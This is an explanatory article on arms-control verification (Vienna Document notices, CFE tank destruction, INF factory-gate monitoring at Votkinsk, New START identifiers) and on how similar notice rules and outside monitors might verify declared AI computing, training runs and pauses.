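# Notice Rules and Independent Monitors: Verifying Declared Changes in Military Forces and AI Computing

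## What do notice rules and outside monitors add to a declaration?

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. This definition comes from *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a research centre in London. Verification usually starts from a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds, does or is about to change. Governments declare troops, tanks, missiles and nuclear material to one another, and researchers have discussed similar declarations for the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Because a declaration can be false, agreements often add a duty to give notice by a fixed date and a monitor independent of the declaring party.

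Suppose a government announces that a brigade of 4,000 soldiers and 90 tanks has left its barracks in a border region. From the announcement alone, the neighbouring government learns what the other side wants it to believe, but not when the brigade left, where it went, whether all the tanks went too, or whether they will be back next month. If it owns a reconnaissance satellite, it can photograph the barracks, but an empty vehicle park is as consistent with an exercise forty kilometres away as with a withdrawal.

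Suppose that both governments must give notice of such a move 42 days ahead, the interval in the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. The notice contains the unit, its strength, the day of departure and the destination. The neighbour still has only the other side's word, but it can now check that word at a specific time and place. It can schedule its satellite for the departure and look for ninety tanks at the destination. Moving without notice also becomes a breach in itself, so the neighbour has grounds to complain about an unannounced tank column even if it cannot prove what the column was for. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that notice prevents needless alarm over activity that would otherwise look ambiguous.

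If an inspector is also at the barracks, she can count the tanks as they are loaded onto railway wagons, note their serial numbers and walk through the sheds afterwards. The neighbour then knows, without relying on the declaring government, that the brigade left the barracks that day with that equipment. The inspection can't show that the brigade will stay away, which is a reason to repeat it.

### The working vocabulary

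Treaty drafters have never settled on one set of terms, as UNIDIR and VERTIC acknowledge, and the same word can refer to different duties in different treaties. In the brigade's case, a *notice* is a mandatory declaration of a specific change, due by a fixed time before or after the change.

A *baseline* is the agreed starting inventory against which later changes are measured. Without one, an inspector who sees 90 tanks leave cannot tell whether those were all of them. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the example of a treaty with a baseline of 35,000 troops and a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. The treaty must also specify what the 10 per cent is taken from. If each cut is 10 per cent of the original figure, 17,500 troops remain at the end; if it is 10 per cent of the previous year's total, about 20,700 remain. Inspectors could not resolve that difference of some 3,200 soldiers, most of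 a brigade, by counting more carefully.

A *monitor* is a person, body or device that checks a declaration and is not controlled by the party that made it. The inspector qualifies whether she works for the neighbour or for an international organisation, but an officer from the brigade's own defence ministry does not, even if he is honest. A camera at the gate qualifies if the host cannot tamper with it.

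*National technical means* are a state's own surveillance from outside another's territory, chiefly satellites and the interception of signals. The phrase is also a euphemism for whatever a state's intelligence services know. The neighbour may have good evidence that the brigade never left but be unwilling to show it, because doing so would reveal how good its satellites are. It can more easily present an inspector's count as evidence.

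A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects. It differs from a routine visit because the request amounts to an accusation. Some treaties let the inspection go ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, while others require a vote in favour. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe challenge inspections as a rare last resort and point out that the host has many chances to cause delay unless the rules are tight. Delay matters a good deal when the evidence is something like a tank, which the host can move before inspectors arrive.

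*Managed access* is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may cover equipment with shrouds, switch off computers or confine the inspector to designated areas, sometimes chosen at random. In the barracks, the host could put a sheet over the radio equipment. The inspector is not entitled to know what is under the sheet, but she must be able to confirm that it is not a tank.

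### Correctness and completeness

Suppose that a second brigade moved into a forest camp thirty kilometres away in the week before the first one left, and nobody declared the move. The notice about the first brigade and the inspector's report would both be accurate in every detail, but the border region would hold as many soldiers as before.

The notice was correct because what the government declared was true, but its declarations as a whole were incomplete because they left out things it should have declared. An inspector can test correctness by visiting the places on the list. Testing completeness requires searching places that are not on the list, which are far more numerous, and satellites and challenge inspections are most useful for this. Inspecting the empty barracks could also make matters worse, since UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may use the verification system to claim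 a "clean bill of health".

Nuclear inspectors report separately on whether a state's declared material remains in peaceful use and whether the state has undeclared material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives it wider access to information and places. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and such a protocol in force that year, and the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. An unfinished evaluation is not a sign of cheating, but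 it shows that checking whether a declaration is complete can take much longer than checking what was declared, even for an established inspectorate with extra legal powers.

The difficulty of verification also depends on what the agreement forbids. If the border region must be free of tanks, a photograph of a single tank is enough to show a violation, but if the limit is 90, monitors must also locate 90 others. For this reason, UNIDIR and VERTIC judge that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, though monitors must still look in the right place.

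### From baseline to response

UNIDIR and VERTIC list the parts from which negotiators can build a verification system, including baseline data, cross-checking, inspections and procedures for clearing up ambiguities. Put in working order and applied to the brigade, they make a sequence of six steps:

1. **Baseline.** Each government declares the units that it keeps in the border region, with their soldiers, tanks and locations. Inspectors check the figures before anything moves.
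2. **Notice.** The government states, 42 days ahead, that the brigade will leave with 90 tanks.
3. **Observation.** Satellites and the inspector watch the departure and the arrival.
4. **Comparison.** An analyst sets the observations beside the notice and the baseline. The inspector counted 88 tanks.
5. **Query.** The neighbour asks about the other two.
6. **Response.** The government explains that they are in a repair workshop and offers to show them, or it declines to explain. The neighbour then accepts the answer, asks for a challenge inspection or takes precautions of its own.

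Without the query step, the neighbour would have to either ignore two missing tanks or treat them as a violation. The Vienna Document has a formal version of this step, which the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) summarises. A state with concerns about a militarily significant action can request an explanation from the state responsible. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the concerned state can request a meeting, which other interested states may join. The right to an explanation does not guarantee that the explanation will be true.

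Every step takes time, and a system that gets the facts right can still fail if it is too slow. UNIDIR and VERTIC judge a system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation while the other parties can still act. If the brigade can return in three days and a query takes three weeks, the brigade could be back before the neighbour gets an answer.

### What there is to count in AI

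To apply the sequence to AI, a monitor needs something to count, and the usual candidate is computing power, or *compute*. A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. A computer processes text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. The computation that produces or further develops a model this way is a *training run*.

Large training runs need *AI chips*, specialised processors, such as the American company Nvidia's H100, that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers install them by the thousand in *data centres*, buildings with the electricity, cooling and network cables that let many chips work on one job. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, just as an army might count two half-strength battalions as one.

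The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. If 10,000 chips run for a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak rate of an H100 in training, they can perform at most 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million, or 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so if they average 40 per cent of the peak rate, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in fifty days. A monitor who has only the declared total therefore knows the size of the run but not how many machines to look for, or for how long.

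Once the model is finished, the developer can run it to answer requests, which is called *inference*. Each answer needs a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service answers requests all day. *Deployment* means putting the model to use, either for outside customers or inside the developer's own organisation, where outsiders would not ordinarily notice it. The same chips can often do training one week and inference the next, with no visible change to the outside of the building.

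*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes the case for counting compute rather than something closer to what a model can do. The brief was written by independent scientists, and their views do not bind the United Nations. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and use a lot of power. Few companies have enough chips for the most advanced work, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The board also reports that the compute used to train leading models roughly doubled every six months for a decade. That is about a millionfold increase, so the most advanced work has become harder to hide.

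Many properties of AI models remain hard to verify, even for the people who built them. But the board thinks it is possible, today or in the near future, to verify the amount of compute, how it is divided between training and inference, and where the chips are located. For verification between geopolitical rivals, the board adds, the measuring hardware and software would first have to become much better at detecting and resisting tampering.

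### Changes that could be declared

Notices could cover at least five kinds of change in AI. A notice about any of them could be entirely correct and still leave out something important, just as a correct notice about military forces could omit a brigade hidden in a forest.

| Change | What the notice might contain | What might go undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Number, type, delivery date and destination | Chips that a subsidiary or a foreign partner bought |
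| A new data centre | Location, power supply, number of chips and opening date | A second site, or rented capacity abroad |
| A training run | Planned FLOP, chips in use, start and end dates | Another run on other machines |
| A new model in use | The model, the date and the intended users | Months of earlier use inside the company |
| A pause | The work that will stop, and for how long | The same work under another name or at another site |

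The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a developer can rent data-centre space in another jurisdiction to get round checks based on where the hardware is or where the supplier shipped it.

A pause differs from the other four because there is no arrival or opening to observe. When the brigade leaves, its barracks are empty, but when a developer stops training, the chips stay in place and may still be used to answer customers' requests. The developer is declaring that it is not training anywhere, which is a claim about completeness from the start.

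Some national and regional rules already require AI developers to report on their models, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not regard such self-reporting as a replacement for outside verification. It describes an international proposal, under discussion among computer scientists, that would require a developer to notify its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The compute supplier would verify the notice before granting access to its machines. The requirement would at first apply only to large training runs. However, a developer that owns its data centres is its own supplier, and a rival government would have little reason to accept a check the developer had carried out on itself.

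## How are notices of troop movements in Europe checked?

European governments can send inspectors to check one another's notices of large military exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the states of Europe, with the United States and Canada, agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The commitment was voluntary, and the host could choose whether to invite observers. At Stockholm in 1986, the same states agreed to accept inspectors on their own soil. They also lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and set the notice period at 42 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, each country would have to accept up to three inspections a year, each by a different power, and manoeuvres of more than 75,000 men would need two years' notice.

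Governments feared a surprise attack under cover of an exercise, because an exercise puts armed and fuelled divisions in the field, where an attacker would need them. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, interpreted the Stockholm agreement to mean that no state could mass forces for any purpose without having to account for them promptly and accept inspection.

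The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and a procedure for asking about unusual activity. The states that adopted it now belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, including Russia and the United States. They revised the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It is politically binding but is not a treaty. It covers mainly ground forces, and in Russia it covers only those west of the Urals.

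### What states must declare

Each state sends all the others a list of its forces by 15 December, which serves as the baseline. The list covers every unit down to brigades and regiments, and gives each unit's headquarters location, authorised strength and numbers of tanks, artillery and other major weapons. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) also required states to report planned temporary increases, such as adding more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days.

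By 15 November, each state sends a calendar of the large exercises it plans for the following year. At least 42 days before each one, it sends a separate notice with the exercise's purpose, dates and area and the numbers of troops and weapons. A state must give this notice if the exercise reaches any one of the thresholds in the current rules, most of which the Arms Control Association lists.

| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
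|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops landing by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The brigade in the earlier example, with its 4,000 soldiers and 90 tanks, could therefore leave its barracks without notice. Three such brigades exercising together would have 12,000 soldiers and 270 tanks, so the host would have to announce the exercise but would not have to let anyone watch it.

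### Zapad 2025, from calendar to inspection

Russia and Belarus normally hold the Zapad exercise every four years. Much of the notice procedure for the 2025 exercise was public. In October 2024, a Belarusian defence official announced that more than 13,000 troops would take part, enough to make observers mandatory, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*. Belarus then informed all the participating states, according to Interfax's *Minsk informs Western states about upcoming Belarusian-Russian exercise Zapad 2025*. Belarus also warned that it would not invite Poland, Latvia or Estonia, which it accused of shutting Belarusian observers out of their own exercises.

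In May 2025, Belarus said it would almost halve the number of troops in the Zapad 2025 exercise. Valery Revenko, the defence ministry's head of international cooperation, explained in BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025) that observation was therefore no longer mandatory. The Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad-2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* pointed out that the exercise might even have fallen below the threshold for notice. Belarus still promised to give notice, and by August it had invited observers from every participating state.

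The exercise ran from 12 to 16 September. The Russian delegate Bushuev (2025) said in *Russia’s military transparency and NATO countries’ provocative military activities* that observers from 23 countries, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye, attended the Belarusian part. A Belarusian official said in Pozirk's *US diplomat monitors Zapad-2025 drill in Minsk region* (2025) that Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had declined their invitations.

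*A moderate demonstration of power* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Lithuanian intelligence expected 30,000 troops in all, including 8,000 in Belarus. The Belarus figure is roughly consistent with half of the original 13,000. But if the Lithuanian total is also right, the observers in Belarus could see little more than a quarter of the troops taking part.

Observers follow a programme that the host has arranged, but an inspection begins with a request from another state and needs no invitation. Under the OSCE's published 2011 text, the inspecting state names the area and sends its request at least 36 hours before its team plans to arrive. The host has 24 hours to reply. Up to four inspectors can then spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both. They can take photographs, use binoculars and hear briefings from commanders, but they cannot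 enter sensitive sites or climb into vehicles. The inspecting state sends its report to all the participating states within 14 days. Russia had stopped accepting inspections in January 2022, so Lithuania, for example, could not have used these rules to inspect a training ground in western Russia during those five days.

An *evaluation visit* checks the baseline rather than an exercise. Up to three officers spend one working day with a unit at its home base and compare the soldiers and weapons there with the unit's entry in the December list.

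### How much the visits can cover

The OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, a notice from the years when the 1999 rules applied, put the number of these visits at around 150 a year. An encyclopaedia article, *Vienna Document*, gives yearly averages of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits for 1992 to 2012. In 2015, Russia used its own right to send inspectors to Joint Warrior, a British-led exercise.

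But 150 visits is not many for more than fifty states. A state has to accept only three inspections a year, of 48 hours each, so foreign inspectors can spend six days a year checking for undeclared exercises in all of European Russia, unless Russia agrees to more. In a 2010 article, the OSCE complained that states rushed to use these inspections at the start of the year, which left none for the remaining months.

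The quota for evaluation visits is one a year for every 60 units, up to a maximum of 15. A state with 300 units would receive five visits a year, and at that rate inspectors would need 60 years to see every unit once. Visiting states choose the units that interest them, so the coverage is better than this suggests. The quota falls as armies get smaller, and the OSCE reported that the number of visits had dropped sharply for this reason.

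### Exercises below the threshold

Belarus and Russia declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad 2017 exercise, about 300 fewer than the 13,000 at which observers become mandatory. Belarus invited some observers anyway. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, expected more than 100,000 troops. Most later Western estimates were lower, in the tens of thousands, but still several times the declared figure.

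| Exercise | Figure declared in relation to the thresholds | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2017 | About 12,700 in all | More than 100,000 (German defence minister, beforehand) |
| Zapad 2021 | About 12,800 in Belarus | About 200,000 in all (Russian defence ministry) |
| Zapad 2025 | More than 13,000, later almost halved | 30,000 in all, 8,000 of them in Belarus (Lithuanian officials); 100,000 in all (Vladimir Putin) |

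The figures differ partly because they count different things. The Moscow Times (2025) compared 13,000 troops in 2025 with 200,000 in 2021 as evidence that the exercise was much smaller, but the 13,000 probably covers only the part in Belarus. Outsiders do not always give the higher estimate, since a government may want to report a small number in its notice and a large one to the public. Putin claimed 100,000 participants in 2025, according to *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang, 2025), and the Lithuanian estimate was less than a third of that.

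States must give notice of each activity conducted under a single operational command, which leaves room to declare one large exercise as several smaller ones. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes NATO's complaint that Russia divided its large exercises into parts, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. If four forces of 12,000 train in the same week under four commanders, each of the four declarations may be true, and the host need not invite any observers to watch the 48,000 soldiers. To prove that the four were one exercise, an inspector would need to see the orders as well as the troops.

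Russia classed some of the parts as "snap" exercises, which commanders call without warning to the troops. The 42-day rule does not apply to these, so the state gives notice only when the troops begin to move. It has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Russia argued, reasonably, that notice would spoil a surprise test of readiness, but the exemption is also convenient for a government preparing an attack.

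Russia has made a similar complaint about Poland. Bushuev claimed that Poland reported around 8,000 troops to the OSCE for its Iron Defender exercise in 2025, although a Polish deputy minister had publicly said 30,000. Liang puts the number above 30,000. The 8,000 figure comes only from Bushuev, and Poland may have been counting just part of the exercise. NATO members rejected that explanation when Russia gave it.

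Even without splitting, the thresholds are high for modern armies. The states last changed them in 1992, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. The forces that gathered before the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 were too small to require observers. In 2010, the OSCE suggested requiring notice once a force reaches about the size of a reinforced brigade, which might have covered the brigade in the example.

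Russia proposed updates several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed little interest because Russia had suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Later in the decade, NATO members became willing to make updates, but Russia refused. Forty-three states declared in December 2020 that they wanted an update, but they could not adopt one unless the other states agreed.

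### January and February 2022

Under the Vienna Document, a state can ask another to explain unusual and unscheduled military activity of any size. The other state must reply within 48 hours. The two governments can then meet within another 48 hours, and after that either can request a meeting of all the participating states, to be held within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in the spring of 2021, when Russian troops gathered near its border but did not invade. Russia refused to answer, saying it had no duty to, but it let Swiss inspectors into the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod.

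In January 2022, with Russian forces gathering again, Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Latvia asked to inspect Russian forces to check whether they had reached the threshold for notice. Russia refused, citing Covid-19. Latvia's defence ministry objected that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from moving troops on a massive scale. Russia then closed its territory to all inspections and evaluation visits, again citing the pandemic.

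An inspection does not count towards the quota if *force majeure*, an event beyond the host's control, prevents it. No independent body decides whether the reason is genuine. The pandemic was also hard to dismiss as an excuse, because many other states had stopped hosting inspections since 2020.

Allied Resolve opened in Belarus on 10 February. When other states asked about its size, Belarus replied that the exercise was below the threshold for notice, an answer that Estonian officials called "insufficient". Liang puts the number of Russian troops involved at nearly 30,000, more than three times that threshold.

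On 11 February, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activity near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not reply within the 48-hour deadline, and on 13 February Ukraine called for an emergency OSCE meeting, according to *Vienna Document*.

On 15 February, Russia's defence ministry announced that some units of its Southern and Western military districts had finished their exercises and were returning to base. The next day, it released a video of armoured vehicles leaving Crimea by rail. The announcement was a declaration but not a notice under the Vienna Document. The ministry did not provide a full list of units, strengths, routes and arrival dates, or let inspectors watch the departures or arrivals.

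Western governments therefore relied on their own intelligence. On 16 February, Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, said the alliance had seen no de-escalation on the ground. An American official called the Russian claim false and said as many as 7,000 more troops had arrived near Ukraine in recent days. Commercial satellite images showed a new pontoon bridge in Belarus, a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

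On 18 February, at an OSCE meeting that Ukraine had requested, the American ambassador Michael Carpenter estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. His estimate included internal security units and the Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. On 20 February, the day Allied Resolve was due to end, Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay, and Russia invaded Ukraine four days later.

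The video from Crimea may have been genuine. Some tanks could have gone home in the same week that a larger force arrived elsewhere. The announcement would then have been accurate about those tanks but would have omitted the larger movement.

### Was the refusal a warning?

The Vienna Document did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine and could not have forced Russia to stop, because it neither limits the size of armies nor penalizes breaches. The whole procedure can take less than a week, so there was enough time to complete it when Ukraine made its request thirteen days before the invasion, but Russia did not answer.

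Rosa-Hernández argues that the rules nevertheless made it easier for Ukraine and NATO members to call out the build-up in public. This seems right, though the rules deserve only part of the credit. The troop numbers came from American intelligence, and the United States could have published them without the Vienna Document. The procedure put Russia's failure to answer on record and gave the United States a meeting at which to present its estimate to the other states, including Russia's friends.

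Russia's refusal to explain its troop movements in 2022 was not a reliable warning of an invasion, because it had also refused in the spring of 2021 and did not invade until ten months later. The refusal did suggest that Russia had something to hide, since it could easily have calmed its neighbours by answering if it had been planning only an exercise. Russia also refused inspections in 2022, after accepting one the year before. This was stronger evidence, but it was still ambiguous because other countries were turning inspectors away during the pandemic.

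A refusal also provides very little detail. Ukraine needed to know how many troops would come, from which direction and on what day, but could learn none of this from a missed deadline. Refusals also become less informative the longer they continue. Russia now turns down every inspection, so its neighbours would learn almost nothing about its plans for the following month from another refusal.

### Who still complies

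On 16 January 2023, Russia told the other states that it would not supply its yearly data, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). It did not withdraw from the Vienna Document. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023), Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's delegation, said that Russia would not let its data reach Czechia and Ukraine because Czechia had suspended its commitments towards Russia and Ukraine was refusing to take part in the exchange.

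Rosa Hernández (2023) reported in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that 50 of the 57 states had provided their data by February 2023. Another four, Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine, had done so late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years, and Russia refused to provide its data, though its forces were the ones most of its neighbours were most anxious to count. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, had already said that without trust, verification turned into a source of intelligence.

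Belarus announced in mid-2022 that it would resume verification, and it did more over the Zapad 2025 exercise than the thresholds required. Rosa-Hernández warned that if Russia left altogether, Belarus could pass it Western data. By Russia's account, Western states have also become selective. Bushuev claimed in September 2025 that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refused to invite Russia to visit their bases, and that Czechia, Poland and Ukraine marked some of their data as not for every state.

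Many current exercises are too small to require notice. In October 2026, NATO's multinational brigade in Latvia began the largest exercise in its history, with about 3,000 troops, according to UA.News' *NATO has launched the large-scale military exercise "Resolute Reforger 2026" in Latvia* (2026). That is a third of the number of troops that requires notice. The participating states have encouraged voluntary notice of smaller exercises since 2012, but voluntary notice is most useful between governments that already trust each other.

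In June 2026, the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed replacing the exchange of historical data with a shared and continually updated picture of military activity (Vindobona, *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*, 2026). Three months later, the head of the Russian delegation accused Western states of ending a whole series of OSCE military agreements (Novosti, *Zapad se zaglavljuje u militarizaciji*). Neither the Russian nor the American minister was due to attend when the organisation's foreign ministers met in Lugano in December (Deutschlandfunk, *OSZE berät in Lugano über Ukraine und Friedensbemühungen*, 2026). OSCE decisions must be unanimous, so the states cannot lower a threshold or add an inspection to the quota without Russia's consent.

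## How are declared weapons cuts verified?

The Vienna Document entitles governments to information about one another's tanks but does not require them to give any up. Treaties that required cuts relied on item-by-item accounting, in which each party listed its weapons, gave notice when one moved or left the list, and let inspectors compare the list with what they found on site. Inspectors have had much more trouble accounting for weapons that a state destroyed in private or never listed.

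### Destroying tanks under the CFE Treaty

Twenty-two states of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. A summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists four means of verification: inspections, on-site monitoring of destruction, satellites, and a joint group that settled disputes over interpretation. The summary gives the limit on armoured combat vehicles as 36,000, but the treaty sets it at 30,000.

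The treaty, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1993), has separate protocols on reducing equipment and exchanging information. Under the information protocol, each state gave all the others a list of its forces when it signed, another shortly after the treaty took effect in July 1992, and a new one every December. Each list went down to brigades and regiments and gave each unit's location and its holdings in each equipment category. A state also had to report any change of a tenth or more in a combat unit's holdings in a category.

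Inspectors first checked the baseline. The quota for routine inspections was a percentage of each state's "objects of verification", mainly its units and storage depots.

| Period | Length | Routine inspections a state had to accept | Share of required cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the baseline | First 120 days | 20% of its units and depots | None yet |
| Reduction | Next three years | 10% a year | 25% after one year, 60% after two, all after three |
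| Checking what remained | Next 120 days | 20% | Complete |
| Afterwards | No fixed end | 15% a year | Complete |

Suppose that the government in the earlier example had to destroy 60 tanks and took them from the brigade's 90. At least 15 days ahead, it would tell the other states how many tanks it planned to destroy, of what type, from which unit, where and when. Any of those states could then send inspectors. The host could not refuse them, and their visit did not count towards the quota. The inspectors could write down the tanks' factory serial numbers or add their own marks, then return at the end to look for them on the wreckage, so they did not have to stay on site for weeks. The next December list should then show a brigade with 30 tanks, and a routine inspection could check that figure.

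The negotiators also had to agree on what counts as a destroyed tank. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* sets out the permitted methods, any one of which is sufficient if the state follows the instructions. To destroy a tank by cutting, for example, workers took off the turret, cut through the gun barrel near the breech and cut sections out of the hull and turret. Inspectors could check each cut without judging whether a skilled mechanic might rebuild the tank.

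By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. This is among the best supported disarmament claims because inspectors had counted the equipment before the reductions, could watch the reductions and could count again afterwards.

The treaty provided challenge inspections to look for undeclared equipment. An inspecting state could ask to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres that was not on any list. The host could refuse, but then had to give reasonable assurance by other means that the area contained nothing the treaty limited. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023.

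### Equipment that left before the count

The CFE limits applied only west of the Urals, and only to equipment that was there when the states signed. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved equipment east of the Urals, including, by its own account, more than 16,000 tanks and about 25,000 artillery pieces. No agreement forbade the move. If the tanks had stayed, the Soviet Union would have had to declare them and destroy many. Instead, they went into storage in Asia, where CFE inspectors had no right to look for them.

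Western governments also objected when the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to its navy and claimed that the treaty no longer covered their equipment. The Soviet Union settled both disputes in June 1991 by agreeing to count the three divisions' equipment and pledging to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals. The pledge was political and gave foreign inspectors no general right to watch the work. The Soviet Union promised to leave enough visible evidence to show that the weapons were unusable, which in practice meant evidence that a satellite could photograph.

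The 1990 baseline counted only the weapons left after the Soviet Union had moved tanks to Siberia, so even an accurate inspection could not show how many weapons the country had in total. The move did make a surprise attack in Europe harder, because a tank in Siberia needs weeks to reach Germany. When negotiators announce the boundary and the counting date well in advance, each party has time to move weapons across the boundary.

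### The gate at Votkinsk

A state can also undo a cut by building new weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 addressed this problem through monitoring at the factory gate. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them and inspected each other's work. But the Soviet Union could easily have made more. Its plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside.

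Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk from July 1988 and watched the plant's exits around the clock, but they did not enter the production halls. Any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 stage had to stop at the gate, where the inspectors could measure it and examine its load. Missiles left in sealed canisters, and up to eight times a year the inspectors could have one opened. From 1990, they also had a large X-ray machine to measure the second stage of the missile inside a canister. The two governments disagreed about how to operate it, and in March 1990 the plant sent out some missiles without an X-ray image. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

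Monitors at a factory gate do not need to know how many missiles a country owns. The inspectors at Votkinsk could say with confidence that the plant was not adding to that number, but they could not say anything about other plants. If the baseline had omitted fifty SS-20s in a forest, the inspectors would never have found them. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. The missile came from a different design bureau, and INF inspections had ended in 2001.

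American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, until December 2009. Instead of stationing inspectors there, the next treaty, New START, required Russia to notify the United States at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left the plant. American satellites could then watch for the shipment, but no inspector was there to measure the crate.

### New START's list of missiles

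New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

Under New START, each missile and heavy bomber had a *unique identifier*, usually its production number, which the owner could not reassign to another item. The two governments kept a shared database of these items and their locations. *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, lists an annex on inspections with separate parts on identifier procedures, site diagrams and the equipment inspectors could bring. Researchers have proposed similar registers for AI chips.

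Under the treaty, a missile's owner notified the other side when the missile was about to leave the factory and reported its arrival at a depot, generally within five days. The owner also gave notice when it loaded the missile into a silo, sent it for repair or eliminated it. The owner could eliminate a missile by cutting it up, crushing it or blowing it up, and the other side could inspect the remains. By February 2023, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

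Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight were "Type Two" visits to places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host opened its front section with the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said one of them was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

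Eighteen visits could cover only a small share of the weapons, but the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. One missile with an extra warhead, or an identifier that the database placed at another base, would have cast doubt on the whole list. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them.

Converting weapons caused more disputes than destroying them. In February 2018, both governments reported that they had met the limits, but Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had made 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers incapable of nuclear use. A converted bomber still flies, so inspectors had less evidence than they did with a CFE tank, whose hull was in pieces. The two governments never fully settled the dispute.

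### Suspension and expiry

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to still respect the limits, but it stopped sending data and most notices, and the United States withheld its own in response.

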